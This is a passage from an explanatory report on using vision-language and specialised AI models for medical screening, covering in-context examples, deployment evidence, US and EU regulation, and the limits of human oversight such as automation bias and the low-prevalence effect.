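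Other 2026 work also found that the effect varies with the task. In *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for brain and nerve disorders, examples significantly improved MedGemma 1.5 4B's main diagnoses, although they had not helped the same model on either set of retinal photographs. More detailed diagnoses remained difficult even for the leading models. *MedGPT-oss* (2026) reports that, on one task, a single example lowered the score of a medical model called Hulu-Med from 51.0% to 47.0% but raised the score of the paper's own model from 48.8% to 55.6%. The developers of the best-performing model made this comparison, so it deserves some caution.

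### Finding the right place in the image

Screening often requires a model to show where a finding is, so that a person can check it. *In-context adaptation of VLMs for few-shot cell detection in optical microscopy* (Ganguly, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested models on drawing a box around every cell in a microscope image and naming its type. The benchmark has 212 test images and 11 cell types, including blood cells infected with malaria parasites.

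The researchers averaged each model's F1 score over 50 thresholds for how closely a box had to match the expert's. Without examples, the models scored between 0.03 and 0.06 out of 1. The table shows the results with one and six examples, first when the model did the whole task, and then when a separate program, the Segment Anything Model (SAM), proposed the boxes and the model only named their contents.

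| Model | Whole task: one → six examples | SAM finds the cells: one → six examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.05 → 0.07 | 0.24 → 0.29 |
| GPT-5 | 0.07 → 0.09 | 0.26 → 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.05 → 0.07 | 0.21 → 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 0.19 → 0.23 | 0.16 → 0.17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.04 → 0.05 | 0.10 → 0.13 |

For most models, locating the cells was the main obstacle. With six examples, GPT-5's score roughly tripled when SAM located the cells instead, while going from one example to six hardly changed the score. This fits Haupt and colleagues' doubt that examples could fix the misplaced boxes on wrist X-rays.

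Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning is an exception. One example raised its score from 0.06 to 0.19, and it did better on its own than with SAM's boxes. Examples can therefore improve localisation in some models, but a score of 0.23 is still very low, as is the best score with SAM, 0.29. Ganguly and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to densely packed cells and uneven staining, which are rare in the photographs these models mostly learn from.

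### Unusual anatomy and missed disease

In-context examples did not close the accuracy gap between typical and unusual anatomy when Mayer and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on 170 image-question pairs from AdversarialAnatomyBench. Each prompt included one example of typical anatomy and one of unusual anatomy. An unusual example, such as a patient with one fused kidney, might help correct a model's learned prior that everyone has two kidneys. The supplement shows the accuracies only as bars in a chart, so there are no exact figures for how much the examples helped.

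Two further experiments suggest why examples might not be enough. In one, Mayer and colleagues asked for a box around each structure and counted the boxes, so the model never had to state a number. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the right number of boxes for 83.7% of the typical images but only 9.9% of the unusual ones, so its wrong answers were not just a habit of writing "two kidneys". In the other, they compared the image embeddings of two open models. For most questions, the closest typical and unusual images were more alike than two typical images usually were. The encoders may therefore barely capture the difference, although the researchers averaged each embedding over the whole image, which may have hidden small local differences.

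Mayer and colleagues also used only two examples. In the Princeton study of animals with the wrong number of legs, 16 examples did help a large model overcome its prior. Nobody appears to have tried that many on unusual human anatomy, so Mayer and colleagues' result shows that two examples are not enough but leaves open whether more would work.

*From Anatomy to Pathology*, published in November 2026, provides the most recent related evidence. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released before the GPT-6 models, on ultrasound images. The researchers gave the model no labelled examples, only a short code for the part of the body where the probe had been. The code raised the share of fully correct answers from 58.7% to 88.0% for the view and from 47.8% to 82.6% for the anatomical structures. It helped much less with signs of disease, for which the share stayed below 50%.

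### When training is the better remedy

Training on only a handful of labelled images doesn't help much either. Engelstein and colleagues trained the final layer of a general image network on ten ECGs, and it did no better than GPT-4o. Ganguly and colleagues report consistently low scores from YOLO11n, a conventional detector, with six examples. In-context examples are worth trying in this situation, provided the clinic has enough other labelled cases to test whether they help.

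With a few hundred labelled images, training is usually a better choice than prompting. Nouyed and colleagues trained a linear probe on embeddings from MedSigLIP, the image encoder used in MedGemma, using about 464 IDRiD photographs at a time. The probe was right 94.4% of the time, with a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 92.8%. Its J was 0.88, compared with 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the prompted models. On DeepDRiD, which the probe had not trained on, its J fell to 0.68, but this was still higher than the best prompted result, 0.63 from MedGemma without examples.

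Results depend heavily on the choice of encoder and training method. RETFound scored 84.9% on IDRiD when Ayhan and colleagues fine-tuned all its layers, but 77.1% when Nouyed and colleagues fine-tuned only the last two blocks and the final classifier. The second model then flagged nearly every eye in DeepDRiD, including 98.4% of the diseased eyes and 99.2% of the healthy ones. Trained models need testing on a clinic's own images as much as prompted models do.

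A trained detector is the natural choice when the location of a finding matters or the target stays the same for years. In-context examples make more sense when the target changes often or has too few cases to train on. If a model already ranks cases well but flags too many or too few, setting a new threshold is simpler than training a detector or adding examples, as long as the clinic has access to the model's scores.

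| Problem | What examples did | Better remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that software can't read | Fixed: Gemini 1.5 Pro's usable answers rose from 85% to 100% | None needed |
| Flagging nearly everyone | Mostly fixed on ECGs, with written guidance, but sensitivity fell from 100% to 70% | A threshold set on labelled local cases |
| Poorly calibrated confidence | Partly fixed: Gemini 1.5 Pro's error fell from 0.217 to 0.129 | Recalibration, or a trained model |
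| Weak discrimination | Partly fixed in GPT-5.2 and slightly in Grok 2; little change or a loss in several others | A linear probe on a good medical encoder, or fine-tuning |
| Naming the exact abnormality | Partly fixed: GPT-4o rose from 28% to 41% on ECGs, with written guidance | A classifier trained on each condition |
| Finding the right place | Partly fixed in one reasoning model, barely in most others | A separate segmentation program or trained detector |
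| Unusual anatomy | Not fixed by one typical and one unusual example | Unproven; training on more rare variants is one proposal |
| Photographs from another collection | Not fixed: all four prompted models were less accurate on DeepDRiD, even with examples | Local testing, and retraining if necessary |

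## What evidence should come before deployment?

A good benchmark score justifies further testing, but it is weak evidence of how a model would perform in a screening programme. Several steps should come between the benchmark and deployment, each to guard against a different error.

| Step | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Test images the model cannot have seen | The model remembers the images or their labels from training |
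| A strong reference standard | The "right" answers are themselves wrong |
| A threshold fixed before the test | Researchers pick the threshold that happens to suit the test cases |
| A population with real prevalence | A test set full of sick patients hides how many flags would be false |
| Results by subgroup and for rare cases | A good average hides a group whose disease the model misses |
| A prospective trial | The model works on stored images but not with a clinic's own equipment, staff and patients |
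| Monitoring after launch | Performance falls when the scanner, the patients or the model changes |

The vision-language studies described so far used stored images, so none of them was a prospective trial, which follows new patients as they arrive.

### Unseen images and trustworthy answers

Public test sets are a poor basis for a deployment decision because a model may have trained on them. Hunt and colleagues, whose own test used public photographs, recommend testing on newly collected images kept behind access controls and registering the study plan in advance. Such studies often cost tens of millions of dollars, which few academic groups can afford. A hospital could catch the worst problems more cheaply by running the model on its own private archive, as Liu and colleagues did with cancer scans.

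The reference standard is the method used to decide the correct answer for each case. Hunt and colleagues rank reference standards from level 1, the strongest, to level 4. A level 1 standard is prognostic, meaning its grades predict how the disease will develop. Their own test used a level 3 standard, a vote among three retina specialists who graded the same photographs. If a photograph doesn't show the damage, the specialists will miss it, and a model that clears the patient will be scored as correct. Hunt and colleagues report that testing against level 3 typically overstates performance by 10% to 30% compared with level 1.

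In breast screening, measured accuracy depends heavily on which cancers are counted. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's specialised mammography AI on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The first human reader had caught 43.7% of the cancers, and the AI caught 54.1%. Counting only the cancers found at the original screening would have made the human readers look far better, because it would have excluded most of the cancers they missed.

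### The bar for autonomous eye screening

An autonomous system gives a patient a result without a doctor reading the image. According to Hunt and colleagues, US regulators expect such systems to have a lower confidence bound above 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, measured against a level 1 standard. This bound is the lowest value that the test result reasonably supports. It accounts for chance, since a model that finds 88% of cases in a small test might find fewer in the long run.

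GPT-4o failed this test by a wide margin. At a threshold that gave it a passing sensitivity of 88%, its specificity was only 63%. Even those figures are probably too high, because Hunt and colleagues used a fixed rule to choose the threshold but applied it to the same 874 patients on whom they measured performance. A threshold chosen on one group of patients often does somewhat worse on the next, so a deployment test should fix the threshold's value beforehand, not just the rule for choosing it.

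The 80% bar suits common conditions better than rare ones. A model with exactly 80% sensitivity and specificity would be right in slightly more than half of its flags at that test's prevalence of about one in five, but in only about 4% of them at a prevalence of 1%.

### How many people a test needs

Only people who have the condition count towards sensitivity, and in screening they are scarce. A simple formula for the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is

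lower bound = p − 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

where p is the observed sensitivity and n is the number of people with the condition. Suppose a model finds 88% of them. For the lower bound to be 80%, the part after the minus sign must equal 0.08, which gives an n of about 64. If 1% of people have the condition, researchers have to screen about 6,400 to find those 64. The number rises steeply as the observed sensitivity gets closer to the bar.

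| Observed sensitivity | Cases needed for a lower bound of 80% | People to screen at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 3,500 |
| 88% | 64 | 6,400 |
| 85% | 196 | 19,600 |
| 82% | 1,418 | 141,800 |

These are minimums. The simple formula underestimates the number of cases needed when samples are small, and the more reliable Wilson interval requires about 97 cases instead of 64. If a model's true sensitivity is 88%, its measured sensitivity will also fall below that by chance in roughly half of all 64-case trials, and it will fail them. An 80% chance of passing requires about 175 cases, or 17,500 people.

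Specificity is much easier to measure because a trial of 6,400 people includes more than 6,300 without the condition. An observed specificity of 81% would be enough to put the lower confidence bound above 80%.

Adding known positive cases from a hospital clinic could save researchers effort, but would probably lead them to overestimate sensitivity in screening. Patients who have already reached a clinic tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to see.

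### Results for each group

A trial large enough to measure average performance can be far too small to measure performance in a particular group. If a group makes up a tenth of the population and has the same 1% prevalence, a trial would have to screen about 64,000 people to find 64 cases in that group. Rare anatomy is even harder to test, because a trial of 6,400 people would include only about 13 with a horseshoe kidney, and probably none of them would have the condition. Rare variants therefore need a test set collected specifically for them, like the one Mayer and colleagues built.

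The most detailed evidence on demographic gaps concerns CheXzero, the CLIP-type chest X-ray model. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it matched or beat radiologists on three findings in a set of 666 X-rays, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But at its chosen threshold, its rate of missed findings differed more between groups than the radiologists' did. In a much larger collection from Boston, the model was more likely to call sick patients healthy if they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40, and the rate was higher still for Black women. The rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

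The groups that CheXzero wrongly cleared most often were also those it wrongly flagged least often. A single threshold produces this pattern when one group's scores run lower than another's, so part of the gap may come from the threshold rather than from worse discrimination. Younger patients may also have had milder disease. To separate these explanations, a study should report each group's AUROC, along with its sensitivity and specificity at the shared threshold.

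Yang and colleagues also tested 48 findings in a Spanish collection. For 31 findings, the rate of missed cases differed by more than 5 percentage points between the sexes, and for 45, it differed by more than 20 points between the youngest adults and people over 80. The largest age gap, for a breathing tube in the neck, was 100 points, which suggests that some of these groups contained very few patients.

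Evidence on newer general-purpose models is weaker. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa et al., 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published cases, changing only the race and sex stated in the patient's history. It concludes that the models are biased, because 10 of 216 comparisons between racial groups were statistically significant. But it didn't correct for the number of comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 11 significant results. The images stayed the same, so the test couldn't show whether the models read some groups' scans less well than others'.

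A small performance gap between demographic groups can mean that a model is equally poor for everyone. In *FairLLaVA* (2026), a paper about reducing such gaps, Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest differences by race and age in the quality of its chest X-ray reports, but its overall score was 16.1, compared with 34.3 for the paper's own model.

Specialised training may help. *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI* (2026) presents a medical model whose accuracy on chest X-rays varied by at most 5.7 points between age groups, compared with 11.8 to 14.4 points for three human experts. These are the developers' own figures, based on accuracy averaged over 26 conditions. Accuracy can be similar across groups even when a model misses more disease in one and raises more false alarms in another.

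### What strong evidence looks like

The best evidence for AI in screening comes from a trial of Transpara, a neural network built specifically for mammograms rather than a vision-language model. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammogram reading supported by Transpara or to standard reading by two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that Transpara sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and also helped the radiologists make decisions.

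Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, and AI support reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. An interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical work.

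The trial's main strength is that it counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Without that count, researchers can't tell how many cancers a screening missed. Sensitivity could also rise without any benefit to the women if the software led radiologists to find more cancers that would never have caused harm. Fewer interval cancers would be better evidence of benefit. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the published rates imply that it amounts to about a dozen women, even in a trial of this size. The position paper adds that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit.

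MASAI therefore supports using one specialised program alongside radiologists. It provides no evidence about prompted general-purpose models, or about any AI that reads mammograms without a radiologist.

Before a full trial, a cheaper step is to run the model in a working clinic without letting its output affect anyone's care. Google's mammography system ran this way at 12 British sites, on 9,266 cases. It had already been tested retrospectively on more than 100,000 mammograms, but the live data differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibrating.

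Retrospective studies also can't show how people will behave. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 stored breast scans. The analysis suggests that sending only high-risk scans to a second radiologist could cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. That estimate can't account for any change in how carefully the first radiologist reads a scan the software has labelled low-risk.

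### Why a prompted model is harder to certify

Even for specialised software, test results apply to the version tested. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of an approved mammography model on Norwegian screening data. Version 1.7 gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 to 93.5%. The update looks like an improvement, but it also changes which women would get a second radiologist under a rule like the one in the MASAI trial, which used version 1.7 of Transpara.

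A general-purpose model has more parts that can change. Hunt and colleagues had to hold constant what they call a bundle: a dated model version, the prompt, the image size, the output format, the randomness setting and the threshold. In-context examples are also part of the bundle. If the system retrieves examples for each patient, the bundle includes the bank of labelled cases and the encoder used to search it, so adding one case to the bank changes the device.

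A change to any of these parts calls for a new test, because small changes can have large effects. Reversing two answer options greatly changed MedGemma's results, and adding five labelled photographs greatly changed GPT-4o's. A clinic often doesn't control the model version, and if the developer withdraws the version it tested, the test results no longer apply to a model the clinic can use.

A clinic could keep a locked set of its own labelled cases and run the old and new bundles on it before switching. This would detect a collapse in performance but not a modest decline. With 64 positive cases, a five-point fall in sensitivity means about three more missed patients, which could easily be chance. The set also loses its value if staff use it to choose between prompts, since the prompt they choose may just suit those cases.

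### The rules in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but has no specific policy yet for devices built on generative models. It published a discussion paper on the subject on August 18, 2026. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance, and the paper sets no requirements for evidence. In September, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way. Comments on the paper closed on October 19. *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, counts more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice.

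The paper describes risk in terms of how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. For approval, it outlines a competency assessment, which the FDA based loosely on how physicians train and qualify. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the assessment would combine benchmark tests with clinical confirmation. Depending on the risk, confirmation could mean a test on past patients' data, a silent run like Google's in a live clinic, or a prospective study.

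Several of the FDA's questions concern changes after approval. A company might agree in advance with the agency on which updates it can make without a new application, under a "predetermined change control plan." Developers of general-purpose models might file confidential information about them for the FDA to consult when it reviews products built on those models. It is still unclear how a device maker would notice that someone else's model had changed.

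The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty at approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This looks risky for screening because follow-up tests reveal false alarms within weeks, but misses may take years to discover. Having experts reread a sample of cleared cases, one of the options in the paper, would be slow. For the invented model with 88% sensitivity and 63% specificity, at a prevalence of 1%, reviewers would have to reread about 520 cleared cases, on average, to find one miss.

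According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), a separate change in January 2026 will ease FDA enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis to a health professional. This change is less relevant to image-based screening because the US law that exempts such decision-support software from device regulation does not cover software that analyses medical images.

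### The rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classes many AI-based medical devices as high-risk. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the main duties for high-risk systems as risk and quality management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and a formal conformity assessment. These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 delayed them from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. For stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, the duties now start on December 2, 2027.

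The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records only one such standard so far, on quality management. Until 2028, medical AI still has to meet the EU's existing rules for medical devices.

The dates could change again. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that in May 2026 the Council and Parliament rejected a European Commission proposal to remove most of the AI Act's direct requirements for medical devices. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, notes that a pending revision of the device rules could still make those rules the primary framework.

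The law firm Cooley explains that the amendment moved AI safety components in machinery out of most of the high-risk regime and under the EU's machinery rules. In construction, this change would probably apply to a camera that stops an excavator when a worker comes close.

Cooley also notes that a high-risk system already on the market before its deadline is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. A prompted system could lose this exemption if a new model version or a rewritten prompt counts as a significant change. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, but meeting them doesn't show that a model can detect a disease.

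### Licensing a model for one task

Hunt and colleagues describe another possible route, without endorsing it outright. A US state medical board could license a general-purpose model to assist a doctor with a single task, such as the diabetic eye examination. They compare this to licensing physician assistants. The licence would cover one fixed bundle, which would first have to pass rigorous testing on that task, and the AI's creator would be liable for its errors.

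Their case for the idea starts with doctors, whom boards license on the basis of training and examinations. Hardly anyone measures a doctor's accuracy on a particular task. Hunt and colleagues cite two older studies in which ophthalmologists detected only 30% to 40% of diabetic eye disease when judged against a level 1 standard. Those doctors would have failed the FDA's test for a machine. A licence might also bring useful systems to patients sooner, since Hunt and colleagues see regulatory complexity as a main barrier to adoption.

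That last argument is weak on their own evidence. They report that more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices had FDA clearance by 2025 but only a small share were in meaningful use. If so, much of the difficulty must come after clearance, for example in payment or fitting the software into a clinic's work, and a licence would not remove it.

Hunt and colleagues raise the main objection themselves. A model that only has to match an average clinician may become a cheap substitute for one, whereas current device rules push developers to do better than clinicians. They also acknowledge unresolved questions about liability and bias. A licensed model would also repeat its errors in every clinic that used it, whereas one doctor's errors affect only that doctor's patients. And licensing would save much work only if boards accepted weaker evidence than the trials described above, since those trials are the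 expensive part.

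## What can human oversight catch, and what can it miss?

People can correct a model's errors only in the cases they review, which depend on how a service divides the work between people and the model. Even in those cases, a person may accept a wrong answer or overlook a rare finding. Most of the evidence comes from specialised software or simulated advice, not vision-language models, but the human weaknesses it reveals probably also apply to people checking vision-language models.

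### Which cases reach a person

In the hypothetical programme from the first section, a model with 88% sensitivity and 63% specificity screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the condition. If people review only the flagged cases, they have 3,751 to read. A perfect reviewer would dismiss all 3,663 false alarms and keep all 88 true positives. The programme's sensitivity would still be 88%, because nobody would review the 12 people with the condition whom the model cleared.

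The table compares this with two other arrangements. The last row comes from the earlier invented example of a model that abstains on 3,000 cases and clears the rest. Because that is a different model, the row doesn't show that abstention is generally worse.

| Arrangement (10,000 people, 100 with the condition) | Cases a person reads | People with the condition whom no person checks |
|---|---|---|
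| A person reviews only the model's flags | 3,751 | 12 |
| A person reads everything, with the model as second reader | 10,000 | 0 |
| A person takes only the cases on which the model abstains | 3,000 | 40 |

Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they miss 30% of the people with the condition, about the same as radiologists in a clinical experiment described below. If they reviewed only the cases the model flagged, they would miss another 26 people, and the programme would find 62 of the 100. If a person instead read every case and the service followed up anyone flagged by either the person or the model, both would miss only about 4 people, assuming the person's errors are unrelated to the model's. In practice they would miss more, since small or faint abnormalities are hard for both to detect.

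Following up every flag from either reader would also add the person's false alarms to the model's. Swedish breast screening handles this with a consensus discussion, in which two radiologists decide together whether to recall a woman either reader has flagged.

AI can also check images after people do. Yao and Chae discuss a French study that used AI to recheck mammograms that radiologists had classified as normal or benign. This can catch what radiologists miss, but it doesn't reduce the number of images they have to read.

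People who review a system's alerts cannot catch a threat that the system fails to flag. Antioch High School in Nashville had a working AI gun detector when a shooting took place there in January 2025, but the detector issued no alert before the gunfire began, according to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026). One student died, and a survivor has sued.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own evidence. Dratsch and colleagues tested it by giving 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them, making the first 10 correct to establish trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists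 rated correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison is between good and bad advice, so part of each gap reflects the benefit of good advice, and the gaps don't measure how much worse the radiologists did than they would have alone. A wrong category doesn't always change a patient's care, since two neighbouring categories can lead to the same decision.

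False alarms can mislead people too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI markings. Where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. If a service relies on junior staff to dismiss a model's false alarms, many may therefore get through.

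*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference among 20 radiology residents in Türkiye. The residents read 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. In the malignant cases, junior residents chose the right management 92% of the time with a suitable estimate and 48% with a misleading one. For senior residents, the figures were 88% and 96%. Each percentage is based on only about 25 answers, and the residents read written descriptions instead of images.

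The wording of a system's advice also affects what people miss. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) asked 152 people without medical training to look for cancers in mammograms, with a text message as the only computer aid. Participants missed more cancers when every image came with a verdict than when a message appeared only on suspicious images. An explicit "Cancer Absent" may have discouraged them from searching further. A vision-language model normally gives an answer for every image, so a screening service might miss fewer cancers if it hid the negative answers until a person had finished reading the image. This needs testing with professionals, and the advantage would disappear if readers came to treat the lack of a message as an all-clear.

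### When the model explains itself

A vision-language model can also give reasons for its answer, which might help a person spot a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital studied this in the August 2026 *Radiology* paper on chest imaging. Ten readers judged 100 cases with advice from one of two OpenAI models. GPT-5, which worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was far more accurate than GPT-4o, which worked from the images themselves.

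AuntMinnie reports the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio above 1 means an outcome became more likely, and one below 1 means it became less likely.

| Factor | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Higher model confidence | The reader used the advice appropriately | 3.82 |
| Greater reader expertise | The reader used the advice appropriately | 2.06 |
| Better rationale from the model | The reader rejected a correct suggestion | 0.79 |
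| Better rationale from the model | The reader accepted an incorrect suggestion | 1.71 |
| Greater reader expertise | The reader accepted an incorrect suggestion | 0.54 |
| Greater reader confidence | The reader accepted an incorrect suggestion | 0.80 |

If a reader had a 50% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise that chance to about 63%, and an odds ratio of 0.54 would lower it to about 35%. Good explanations made readers more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong, while expertise gave some protection against wrong advice.

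In one case, the model misdiagnosed a mass in a woman's chest wall as synovial sarcoma, a cancer. The correct diagnosis was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura (the lining around the lungs). The model's explanation was detailed and plausible, and four of five readers accepted it. In another case, three of five readers initially had the wrong diagnosis, but all five got it right after the model correctly suggested a fungal infection.

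High model confidence helped here because it tended to accompany correct answers. It could hurt when a model is often confidently wrong, as The Decoder reports many open-weight and medically trained models are. The cases were diagnostic puzzles, so the study doesn't show how readers would behave after hundreds of normal images in a row.

### People miss more when targets are rare

Even without AI, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a classic laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when a hundredth did.

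Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in one sitting, at a prevalence of 50%.

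The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the session. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, although that difference could be chance. Besides the difference in prevalence, the radiologists knew that the session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful.

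The low-prevalence effect is mostly a change in people's threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't change consistently. The effect did not differ significantly between professionals and novices. The true effect may be smaller than the average, because small studies reported the largest shifts. Immediate feedback after each image, which clinics rarely provide, also strengthened the effect.

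If a model sends only flagged cases to the reviewer, prevalence is higher among the cases the reviewer sees, but not necessarily by much. In the invented programme it rises from 1% to 2.3%, so the reviewer still dismisses more than 40 cases for every real one. Prevalence among the cleared cases falls to about 0.2%, which would make the remaining disease even easier to overlook if someone did read those cases.

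### Prevalence and advice together

Both effects appear in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024). Three radiologists read 758 old Swedish screening mammograms, half from women with cancer. They first read them without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with a commercial mammography system whose threshold matched radiologists' specificity in ordinary screening.

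| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening, no AI | 61.2% | 98.4% | 0.60 |
| Experiment, no AI | 81.0% | 67.3% | 0.48 |
| Experiment, with AI | 74.9% | 86.0% | 0.61 |
| AI alone | 68.9% | 96.0% | 0.65 |

With so many cancers in the list, the radiologists flagged far more women than the original readers had. The AI's advice then moved their decisions back towards its own operating point. In individual readings, they changed 168 decisions from positive to negative and only 6 from negative to positive. After the consensus discussions, they missed 39 cancers they had found without AI and found 16 they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. Average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13.

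The radiologists had a higher J with the AI than without it, but a lower J than the AI alone. A programme that gives more weight to misses than to false alarms might still prefer the radiologists' higher sensitivity. The radiologists also lacked the earlier mammograms they would normally have for comparison. Still, the experiment shows that adding a person to a model doesn't automatically combine the strengths of both.

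### Loss of skill

Human oversight also depends on people staying able to do the task themselves. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues raised doubts about whether doctors keep this ability in colonoscopy, where AI helps them find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The team compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, some before the centres introduced AI and some after it had become routine. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

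HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so the true change could be small or very large. The Hospitalist reports that each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the result.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that AI caused the decline. The doctors examined different patients before and after AI exposure, and the detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctors' skill. The link with AI exposure remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but workload or other changes at the clinics could have contributed. The study also involved only one AI system. Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have searched less carefully when it was off, rather than suffered a lasting loss of ability. Either would be a problem for a service that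 expects people to take over when the model fails.

### A cancelled alert that still brought armed police

On October 20, 2025, a gun detector at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, wrongly flagged a 16-year-old student who was holding a bag of crisps. The system, Omnilert, is a dedicated weapons detector that monitors school cameras, not a general-purpose vision-language model. Human reviewers caught its mistake within two minutes, but police still came. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

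- **7:04 p.m.:** Omnilert sent an alert for review.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.:** School safety staff and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 p.m.:** The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.
- **7:23 p.m.:** The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

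Police handcuffed the student at gunpoint, according to Stevens (2025) in the *AFRO* newspaper. The principal had not noticed the cancellation. The Baltimore Banner reports that Maryland's education inspector general found that anyone zooming in on the image on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the alert, although the reviewers were meant to decide how to respond. The inspector general could not verify that staff had attended the original training, because the school system supplied no attendance logs.

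The detector made the first error, but the dangerous failure was in how people handled the alert. The principal could start a police response without learning the reviewers' decision. The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, have everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. A more direct fix would be to send an alert to everyone else only after a reviewer confirms it, though this would delay the response to a real gun.

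### What EU law asks of the overseer

Human oversight is one of the AI Act's delayed duties for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
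- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

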